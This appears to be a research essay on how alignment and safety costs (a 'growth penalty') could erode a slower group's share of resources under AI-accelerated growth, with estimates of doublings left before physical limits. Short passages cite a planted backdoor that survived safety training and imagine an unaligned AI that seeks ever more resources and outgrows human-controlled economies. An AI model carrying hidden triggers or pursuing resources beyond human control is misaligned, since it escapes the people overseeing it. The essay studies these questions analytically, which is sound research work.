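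Other methods seem to reduce capabilities less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's original training, without new algorithms, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, says these trade-offs depend on how researchers train and test the model, and advises against assuming that some loss is unavoidable. Even an accurate measurement of the drop in test scores wouldn't tell us τ, because nobody knows how much economic output a point on a test corresponds to.

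OpenAI's monitoring gives a more useful figure because its overhead recurs and is measured in computing power. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the AI it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, this leaves about 17% less for useful work. If chips were a group's only capital and all their work needed monitoring, τ would be 17%. But OpenAI required this monitoring only for certain uses of its most capable models, and the overhead varied a lot among them, so the figure for the whole company must be lower.

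Losing 17% of computing power would slow research by only about 9% in Gan's main scenario, where the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. The square root is an assumption of the model, and research pace is only one influence on economic growth, but the share of computing power lost is clearly a poor measure of the growth penalty.

Anthropic disclosed that during a sample week in July, safety research received 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. This looks like a proportional cost, but one week can't show whether the share stays constant as the company grows. Some safety research may also make products more useful, which would offset part of the cost.

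Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tests how the effort needed for alignment changes with model size. If the effort doubles whenever model size doubles, it takes a constant share of a budget that grows in proportion to the model, which would fit a constant growth penalty. For one family of open models, Canale found that the computing power needed to keep the success rate of attacks below 10% grew more slowly than model size, as size to the power of 0.60. Each doubling of size then raises the computing power needed by 52% but lowers its share of the budget by 24%.

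A falling penalty could make a large difference, since the missed doublings are the sum of ε over all the doublings. If the penalty started at 10% and fell by 24% with every economic doubling, the group would miss only 0.41 doublings in total, even if growth never ended. It would keep 75% of its relative share, compared with 5% after 44 doublings at a constant 10%. Nobody has shown that economic penalties fall like this, and the 24% rate comes from one cost in one family of models.

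Canale also tested a second family of models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the cost of correcting false answers hardly changed with size. But a planted backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it sees a trigger, survived safety training at four of five sizes when the trainers didn't know the trigger. Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured the relation between size and alignment effort, and makes no claim about today's most advanced models. Canale also proves that, among the risks developers correct, the one whose cost grows fastest eventually dominates the total. Lowering the cost of correcting most risks would therefore not keep the penalty low if one high-cost risk remained.

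## What changes when AI packs many doublings into a few years

With a 10% growth penalty, the slower group loses 6.7% of its relative share per doubling at any speed of growth, but faster growth brings the losses closer together. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano imagined a world economy that doubled between 2025 and 2035, doubled again by 2040, and then took two years, one year and six months over the next three doublings. These five doublings would take 18.5 years, compared with a century at 20 years per doubling.

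Either way, the slower group keeps 71% of its relative share. On Christiano's timetable, though, it loses about 0.7% a year during the first doubling and then 6.7% in the final six months. Three of the five doublings happen in the last three and a half years.

Suppose people need three years to notice that they are falling behind and to fix the cause. In that time, they lose 2% of their relative share if the economy doubles every ten years, but 34% if it doubles every six months.

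### Growth since Christiano's sketch

Christiano meant his dates only as an illustration. He wrote that he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, and he expected the world economy to reach doubling times of a few years within about 20 to 80 years.

For world output to double between 2025 and 2035, it would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year, about twice its 3.7% rate between 2000 and 2019. There was no sign of such a jump by 2025. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) discusses tests that William Nordhaus designed to detect an approaching growth explosion. Nordhaus had found that growth wasn't rising and that computers and software weren't taking over the capital stock. Both findings still held in data up to 2025.

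One reader of Christiano's post thought growth might already have peaked. The reader pointed out that world output had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. Before that, apart from rare fluctuations, the economy had always grown faster after three doublings. Long-range forecasts from the OECD and the accounting firm PwC also showed growth declining up to 2050. Christiano replied that his figures leave out the benefit of new kinds of goods, which makes recent growth look slower but easier to compare with the distant past. He accepted that extending the long historical curve is speculative, but didn't think it was more speculative than extending 40 years of slowing growth.

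However, curves of this kind have a poor record. According to the Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, the scientist Heinz von Foerster found equations in the 1950s that fitted past data on human population surprisingly well, but predicted that the world would end on 13 November 2026 when extended forward.

Researchers also disagree about how well such a curve fits the past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that a standard model of accelerating growth may stop predicting an explosion when a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. He also thought the model probably exaggerated how much innovation drove growth before modern times. Cold Takes still calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, though without much confidence. History alone gives weak support for Christiano's sequence, so the case for it depends mostly on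 what AI could do.

### Machines that build machines

For much of history, growth may have led to more growth. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened once people in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra workers. If AI could do people's jobs, an economy could again turn output into workers, this time by building them.

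In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, machines can do every job. Output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces. Today, most machines are of little use without people to run them. In this model, machines can produce more machines on their own, so output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If A rises as well, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

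Natural resources would slow this growth, since nobody can make more land. Trammell and Korinek estimate that resources earn less than 5% of income. They show that if technology improves at rate g, the economy grows at g/(1 − α), where α is the share of income earned by things that people can accumulate. Today α is about 33%, and full automation would raise it to 95%. Technology that improved by 1% a year would then support growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. They assume that the resource share stays constant, so their formula would overstate growth if resources became a tighter constraint as the economy expanded.

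Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They calculate that this could happen even without any technological progress after human-level AI arrives, provided the hardware to replace one worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests.

An estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, combined with the price of AI chips, gives a cost of $15,000 per worker. An economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which is quite normal. But if replacing a worker took ten times as much hardware, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain by much more than a factor of ten, and nobody knows whether AI would need more or less computing power than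 the brain does.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids some of this uncertainty by starting from the physical inputs that factories use. It uses US government tables for 398 industries, which show, for example, how much steel and electricity go into making machinery. It adds robots and computers to replace every worker, then finds the mix of industries that reproduces itself fastest. With allowances for poorer mines and construction delays, this economy would double about every nine months if machines ran around the clock, and every 14 months if they ran at the highest rate that plants could reportedly sustain in an emergency. With typical consumption subtracted from output, the doubling times are about 14 and 26 months.

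Labor costs matter less here than in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the central estimate, the economy would double in just over two years at today's operating hours, before allowing for mines, delays and consumption. Making the factories and heavy equipment is the slowest part of the process.

These figures are for an economy that has already automated all work and shifted most of its resources into heavy industry and construction. The analysis estimates that this shift would take several years. But better methods might make the economy grow faster.

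### Research by machines

AI could also speed up growth by doing research. How much this would help depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the US economy which implies that research effort has to rise about eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology improving at the same rate.

Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. When technology doubles, output and the number of machines roughly double, so research effort doubles too. Sustaining the pace of progress would take eight times the research effort, so progress slows unless the human population grows. In this model, automating research raises long-run growth in technology only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

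The answer could be very different in the industries that matter most for AI. Semiconductor research has needed only about 15% more effort for each doubling in chip efficiency, ignoring help from progress elsewhere. Estimates for software also suggest that each doubling requires less than twice the effort. If these two industries could supply most of what automated research needs, progress might be self-reinforcing.

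Even if it didn't, research could speed up a lot for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers. The total computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months. A temporary burst of research might then produce machines that can automate everything else.

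### How many doublings the forecasts imply

Most forecasts put growth well below Christiano's sequence. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, simulated growth in an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In the first, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the second, AI agents can replace workers and researchers entirely, and buying more computing hardware adds more agents.

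Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, growth averaged 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents, compared with 1.8% without further AI. A few simulations with extremely fast growth raised the average for agents, and the median was 4.6%. The most important assumption, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold, was how many agents a given amount of hardware could run. In about 2% of the simulations, agents were so inefficient or hardware so scarce that the economy with agents grew slightly more slowly than the one with tools.

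Sytsma calls the agent scenario an upper bound on the economic benefits because it assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labor, that developers succeed in aligning it, and that the transition causes no disruption. Yet its average growth is far below that of the fully automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. This is partly because Sytsma averages over 20 years, including the early years with few agents, while the industrial analysis starts after automation is complete.

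The next table converts several of these growth rates into doublings and applies a 10% growth penalty. It assumes that the faster group grows at the given rate every year for 20 years.

| Growth of the faster group | Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Relative share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8% a year (Sytsma, no further AI) | 39 years | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 3.7% a year (world, 2000–2019) | 19 years | 1.1 | 0.93 |
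| 5.8% a year (Sytsma, agents, average) | 12 years | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| 30% a year (Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold) | 2.6 years | 7.6 | 0.59 |
| Full automation, emergency hours, after consumption | 2.2 years | 9.1 | 0.53 |
| Full automation, around the clock, after consumption | 1.2 years | 16.7 | 0.31 |

With the same penalty, the slower group could lose 4% of its relative share in two decades or more than two thirds, depending on how many times the economy doubles. The number of doublings implied by the RAND averages is much closer to that of ordinary growth than to that of explosive growth. A rise from 1.8% to 5.8% a year would transform living standards, but it would add only about one doubling by 2045.

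Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that figure. They cite an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson, who gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Most economists and managers expect much less. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three.

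The executives may be right about the next three years, but none of their firms has experienced full automation, so their views may tell us little about it. Trammell and Korinek point out that if automated research starts the acceleration, economic data would give almost no warning. The lack of warning is a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility of an acceleration, but it also means the theory makes few predictions anyone can check in advance.

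### What could keep growth slow

An economy might automate most work and still depend on people for the rest. Suppose it needs every task in fixed proportions, machines are plentiful, and people spread themselves over the tasks that machines can't do. Each time the number of those tasks halves, people can do twice as much of each, and output doubles. If automation stops once machines do 90% of tasks, output grows tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings, and then returns to slow growth.

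If output grew tenfold over eight years, it would grow by 33% a year, enough to count as explosive. If growth then stopped, the slower group would lose only 21% of its relative share at a 10% penalty, because output would have doubled only 3.3 times. A bottleneck therefore limits the loss of relative share if it caps total growth, but not if it merely delays it.

Energy and minerals could become bottlenecks as well, but probably not soon. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy could keep extracting them. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits seldom calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

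Another objection is that people can't want twice as many goods every year. They may also prefer that other people provide some services, with childcare, sports and religious services as possible examples from Trammell and Korinek. But an economy can grow by building factories and robots even if nobody buys more cars. In Trammell and Korinek's model, people's desire to consume now can't stop growth from accelerating unless their appetite for extra consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer.

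If people's demand for more did fade, they would have less reason to keep investing, and growth could slow. An unaligned AI that wanted ever more resources might not have this limit. Limited human demand could then act as a growth penalty, slowing the human-controlled part of the economy while the AI's part kept growing.

Lower profits from each invention could also hold growth back. In some economic models, firms invest in an invention because it gives them a temporary monopoly. If AI produced new inventions much faster, each monopoly would end sooner and firms would have less reason to pay for the research. This would limit growth more in a market economy than under a government or an AI that pursued growth for its own sake.

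Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most other objections to explosive growth. Governments could restrict the training or use of AI, which might keep growth from ever reaching 30% a year. But the restrictions would have to cover the whole world and last for a long time, even as better algorithms and chips made powerful AI cheaper to build, and countries that broke them would gain a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth, though several are credible enough to make it far from certain.

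### Whether AI research already drives itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which improvements in AI would be enough to speed up AI progress even if developers hired no more people and bought no more chips.

The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that each time efficiency doubles, effort also has to double to keep the same pace of improvement.

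A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. To sustain the process, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double the productivity of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this requires a gain of at least 15% per point. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research productivity by only about 50%, and developers would need more staff and chips to make up the difference.

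The 9% estimate is very rough, and it may already be too low. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on how developers divide their spending between people, experiments and AI assistance. They also say that the gain has been growing, and they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Their result suggests that AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they don't rule out that it could in the near future.

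Crossing the threshold might produce only a short burst. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, training would still use half as much as before, so efficiency would double only once. AI may be especially good at improving steps whose results are easy to check, and those steps could run out.

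Progress in AI research might also fail to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that help people produce goods and services. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, for example if AI lacked data on most practical work. Better scores on research tasks then wouldn't count as economic doublings or change anyone's share of resources until someone used the AI to gain wealth.

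### When each group's growth depends on its own size

So far, both groups have sped up together. If each group's growth depended on its own size, the slower group could lose much more of its share over the same number of doublings.

Let F be the faster group's resources and S the slower group's. Suppose the faster group's growth rate is aF, where a is a constant, so that its growth rate doubles whenever it doubles in size. The slower group's growth rate is (1 − ε)aS. Then:

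dF/dt = aF² and dS/dt = (1 − ε)aS²

If both groups start with one unit of resources, the faster group has F = 1/(1 − at) units at time t and the slower group has S = 1/(1 − (1 − ε)at). The faster group reaches 1,024 units when at = 1,023/1,024. With a 10% penalty (ε = 0.1), the slower group then has 1/(1 − 0.9 × 1,023/1,024), or about 9.9 units. That is about 1% of the faster group's resources, compared with 50% if the two groups' growth rates had risen together.

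| Growth of the faster group | Relative share if growth rates rise together | Relative share if each depends on own size |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 32-fold | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 1,024-fold | 0.50 | 0.01 |

At the start, the slower group's growth rate is 10% lower than its rival's. By the end, it is 99% lower because the slower group is much smaller. The original 10% penalty created the difference in size, which then caused most of the slower group's losses.

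A late start would have a similar effect. If the two groups were equally efficient but one began with 10% less, it would have about 8.9 units when its rival reached 1,024. The one-off loss of 10% would grow into a loss of more than 99% of its share relative to its rival.

This kind of growth can also favor the less efficient group. With a 10% penalty, that group still grows faster than its rival as long as it has more than 1.11 times as many resources, or about 53% of the total. Humans who began with 99% of resources would therefore pull further ahead of an unaligned AI, even if they used their resources less efficiently. The outcome depends on who has the larger self-contained economy when this kind of growth begins.

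### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses the same kind of equation to argue that the leading country in AI might produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. In his example, US output starts at eight times Britain's. If each country's growth rate rises with its own output, British output grows by only 14% by the time US output reaches infinity in the equation. Physical limits would stop actual growth before then, but the US might already be overwhelmingly dominant.

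Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Countries that trade freely with each other grow more as a single economy would, so the relevant size is the whole trading bloc's. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would start three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

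He thinks the AI leader might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be 73%, close to his figure. Britain's rise shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share, though a country that starts with a quarter of world output might find that harder than a small one. However, the US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

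A second difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced computer chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere by two thirds. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward, and an economy that doubled every year could recover its loss in about 19 months. The leader could also separate from other countries gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

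People might also refuse to join a bloc if they foresaw that it could later split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people broke away and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks it unlikely but possible. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI acquired $1 trillion of factories and equipment. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would need nearly nine doublings to catch up. If its monopoly lasted nine more months, it would have to double its factories and equipment every month. Davidson originally thought growth that fast was unlikely to follow soon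 after human-level AI, because he estimated a doubling time of about a year. He later added that it looked more plausible if AI had first improved its own software far beyond that level.

### Copying the leader

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Inventing something is usually harder than copying it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the US for much of the late 20th century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built on American training methods to make its R1 model. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there. German workers might use American AI to learn how to build robots in German factories, and the new equipment would then be in Germany.

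To prevent this, a government would have to block profitable sales and keep secrets from leaking. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a large, coordinated effort of this kind, but he is unsure whether it would. He considers it most likely that the US and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

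Copying might not keep up with very fast growth, though, because a fixed lag puts a country further behind as doublings get shorter. A country that always lagged two years behind the leader would have 93% of the output it would have at the frontier if output doubled every 20 years, but only about 6% if output doubled every six months. A country with its own advanced AI, which could study new products and redesign factories, could probably copy faster. If a country's engineers were all human, copying might take as long as before, in which case the leader would have replaced a machine by the time the country had copied it.

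When groups trade freely and copy each other quickly, growth depends on their combined size, and the penalty rule applies again. Aligned and unaligned AI that sold to the same customers and bought the same chips would fit this case better than two blocs that had stopped trading.

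## How many doublings remain before physical limits

Physical resources limit how many more times the faster group can double, and so how much relative share its rival can lose from a growth penalty. The number of doublings left can be estimated as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the maximum usable amount of a resource to the amount people use now. An economy that could use at most eight times as much energy as today has log2(8) = 3 doublings of energy left.

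Energy is the easiest resource to count, because all production needs some and astronomers know roughly how much the stars give off.

### Energy from the Sun and other stars

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 655 exajoules, or 21 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The estimates below start from 20 terawatts. The two totals are only an eighth of a doubling apart, so the choice of starting figure hardly matters.

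Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square meter at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth intercepts a disk of light with an area of 1.27 × 10^14 square meters, so it receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 1,360 watts per square meter multiplied by the surface area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, according to the physicist Thomas Murphy in *Limits to economic growth*.

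Most other galaxies are unreachable because the expansion of the universe carries them away too fast for anything to reach them. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, estimates that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, even if they travel forever. It also puts the average star in our galaxy at about 5% of the Sun's brightness in blue light. Small stars give off much of their energy as redder light, so the average star's total output is probably somewhat higher than 5% of the Sun's. The last two rows of the table show the result for dim stars and for stars as bright as the Sun.

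| Source of energy | Limit (watts) | Limit / present use | Doublings left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 8,700 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 44 |
| 100 billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10^37 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 81 |
| Reachable stars, at 5% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^46 | 1.9 × 10^33 | 111 |
| Reachable stars, each like the Sun | 7.7 × 10^47 | 3.8 × 10^34 | 115 |

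Even a large error in one of these limits changes the count only a little. If the galaxy has 200 billion stars at 5% of the Sun's output, its limit falls by 90%, but the count falls only from 81 to 77. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the light would lower the count in every row by 2.3.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, use rounder limits from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Their figures imply 9, 42 and 75 doublings. The planetary count is lower mainly because the scale's planetary limit is only about an eighteenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. They also point out that every technology wastes some energy, so no civilization could put all of its starlight to use.

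An economy could get more energy than starlight provides by consuming the stars themselves. Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss the speculative idea that some pairs of stars are living things or machines, in which a dense object feeds on its companion. A black hole feeding this way releases about 2.2 × 10^41 joules a year, which is 68 doublings above present energy use. Even if it turned matter into energy perfectly, it would use up a star with the mass of the Sun in less than a million years, while starlight at the Sun's present rate would last billions.

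Fusion power wouldn't raise the limits much either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) estimates that the galaxy has about 3.3 times as much ordinary matter outside stars as inside them, so turning all of it into new stars would add only about two doublings.

### How much of this energy people might use

Murphy's calculation, which is not a forecast, assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, roughly the pace of the past century, and so doubles every 30 years. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's total output in 1,300. It would reach the output of the whole galaxy's stars 1,100 years later, but Murphy says this is impossible because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

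Recent growth is slower. Energy demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. At that rate, demand doubles every 54 years and would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 700 years.

Murphy thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades and then decline, because growth so far has depended on fossil fuels, which will run out. Those fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. But solar generation grew by about 30% that year, and renewables were the largest source of new energy for the first time outside a recession. This weakens Murphy's argument, although one year of fast growth doesn't show that solar power can replace all fossil fuels.

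Haqq-Misra and colleagues also compare the limits with ten scenarios for the Earth 1,000 years from now, which they had built to be politically, economically and technologically consistent. Energy use is lower than today in two scenarios, rises by no more than about five doublings in seven, and rises by 14 doublings in one. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, but they illustrate that an economy may stop growing long before it uses all the available sunlight.

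### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth has to radiate this heat into space along with the heat from sunlight, and a hotter surface radiates more. Murphy estimates the average surface temperature, in kelvin, as:

T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

F is the sunlight that reaches Earth, 1,360 watts per square meter, and α is the fraction that Earth reflects, 29%. p is the heat civilization produces, in watts per square meter of the disk that catches sunlight. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^−8), which relates temperature to radiation. The extra 33 degrees are a simple allowance for greenhouse gases.

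At 20 terawatts, p is only 0.16 watts per square meter and warms the Earth by a hundredth of a degree. The same formula gives the effect of further doublings, if the added energy comes from a source such as fusion:

| Doublings of energy use | Warming from waste heat |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 1.3°C |
| 10 | 10°C |
| 12.6 | 48°C |
| 13.7 | 85°C (the average surface temperature reaches 100°C) |

After 12.6 doublings, people would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite a similar estimate that 1% annual growth in energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years, or 14 doublings.

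Solar power is a partial exception to Murphy's claim that these limits apply to any energy technology. Sunlight that lands on dark ground turns into heat anyway, so using it first adds no extra heat. Panels warm the planet only if they absorb light that the surface or clouds would have reflected. If people absorbed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the formula gives a warming of about 23°C.

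An economy that stayed on Earth would therefore have to stop well short of 13 doublings, perhaps at seven to ten. To go further, it would have to move most of its industry into space, where it could spread its waste heat over a much larger area.

### Getting more from each joule

Over the 75 years that the Energy Institute's review has covered, energy demand grew sixfold and the world economy 14-fold, or 2.6 doublings of energy and 3.8 of output. The other 1.2 doublings of output came from producing more with each joule. In 2025, the IEA found that output grew by 3.1%, more than twice as fast as energy demand.

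Most machines have little room left to become more efficient. According to Murphy's *Can Economic Growth Last?*, on his blog Do the Math, electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps produce about a third of the light physically possible from the same power. Engines that turn heat into motion or electricity use about two thirds of US energy. Power plants convert 30% to 40% of their heat and car engines 15% to 25%, while an ideal engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature would convert 80%.

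A large efficiency gain in a small sector saves little energy overall. Furnaces and water heaters use a tenth of total energy. Replacing them with ideal heat pumps, which move heat instead of making it, could cut that use by nine tenths, saving 9% of the total. Murphy concludes that overall efficiency could rise about twofold, or perhaps three- or fourfold, which would add one or two doublings.

The Energy Institute's review similarly reports that two thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Eliminating all of this waste would therefore triple the useful energy, which is 1.6 doublings.

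People can also save energy by getting the same benefit in a different way. Murphy's example is online banking, which replaces a trip to the bank. He doubts that such savings can continue forever, because moving cargo, cooking food and heating homes will always need some energy. Computing, which matters most for AI, has much more room to improve.

### The limits of computing

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

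Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts. Each calculation therefore takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, enough to erase some 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. The energy per calculation could halve 24 times before reaching the limit if each calculation had to erase only 16 bits, or 18 times if it had to erase 1,000 bits to clear its intermediate results.

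Newer chips are already closer to the limit, but practical chips would probably never reach it, because a switch that used so little energy would often flip by accident and sending signals along wires also takes energy. The limit is lower for a colder computer. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature, which adds 6.6 doublings. But a cold object radiates heat very slowly, so the computer would need enormous radiators.

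Reversible computing could get around the Landauer limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backward, so it can undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. In principle, this leaves no fixed minimum energy per calculation. But the computer has to run more slowly to waste less energy, so it needs more hardware to do the same work in the same time. It also has to erase bits when it corrects errors. The approach is still experimental, so it would be rash to count on it for many more doublings.

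Other laws of physics limit how fast any computer can run. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 10^51 operations a second on 10^31 bits. He compared this with a computer that performed 10^10 operations a second on 10^10 bits. The limit is 136 doublings above that computer in speed but only 70 in memory. An H100 is already about 17 doublings faster than that computer.

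Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, also physicists, calculated that Moore's law could continue for at most 600 more years for any civilization, even one that colonized space at the speed of light. If computing power doubles every two years, as in the version of Moore's law that the Center on Long-Term Risk uses, that is 300 doublings. Both calculations give upper bounds, and neither shows that anyone could build computers that reach them.

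Total computing is energy use multiplied by efficiency, so doublings of the two add. An economy that used all of the Sun's output on computers 18 to 24 doublings more efficient than an H100 could do 62 to 68 doublings more computing than one that ran H100s on 20 terawatts. The number would be higher if one started from the small part of today's energy that goes to computing. If that part were 1%, the total would rise by another 6.6 doublings.

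### Growth without more energy

Economic output could also grow if people spent more of their money on things that need little energy, such as counseling, art and software. Murphy accepts this can happen for a while, but argues it can't continue for long once the supply of energy and materials stops growing.

Suppose half of the economy depends on physical resources when their supply reaches its limit. If total output then grows tenfold each century, the physical share falls to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free relative to incomes, even though people could not live without them or produce more of them. Murphy thinks this makes no sense, because one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

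In Murphy's example of a more realistic future, activities that don't depend on physical resources can grow from half of the economy to 75% and no further. Total output then doubles only once after physical growth ends, from twice the size of the physical part to four times. Murphy calls the 75% arbitrary. With a cap of 99%, output could grow to 100 times the physical part, which would be 5.6 doublings.

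Murphy's argument shows that necessities couldn't stay cheap if someone could corner the supply, but it doesn't show where the cap would be. Farming has shrunk to about 1% of the US economy without food becoming expensive, but farmers could grow more food when people wanted it, while Murphy is describing a world in which nobody can.

### The argument from atoms

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Limits to growth* (2009) that the economy can't keep growing at its current rate for another 10,000 years. By his numbers, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, output that doubles every 15 years would grow by a factor of about 10^200 in that time. The galaxy holds most of the matter within a million light-years and has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Even after 3,000 years, or 200 doublings, each atom would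 have to support one person.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the Cold Takes blog, made a similar calculation with slower growth. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it doubles 8,200 × log2(1.02) = 234 times and becomes about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today. That is about three of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Hanson on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He expected virtual reality within a century and asked why growth couldn't then continue forever in simulations. He suggested that people might each rule a simulated utopia, and that few would care whether it was accurate in every detail.

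Hanson answered that virtual experiences might be enjoyable but probably couldn't be that valuable. If someone lives at subsistence level and their well-being rises with the square root of income, a standard of living 10^140 times as high would be worth 10^70 times as much to them. They would turn down a guaranteed rise to today's average income, 20 times subsistence, for one chance in 10^69 of that higher standard of living.

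In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tried to imagine how growth could continue despite physical limits. One new experience might be worth 10^85 of today's dollars, or about 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. A risk-neutral person who valued it that highly would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If everyone who has ever lived took this gamble, they would almost certainly all lose.

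He also imagined a "perfect year" in which every second was worth as much as today's annual world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^77 times its present size. That is 257 doublings, or only about 9,000 years of 2% growth. (Karnofsky's own total is ten times higher because he put ten times too many seconds in a year, but the mistake adds only about three doublings.)

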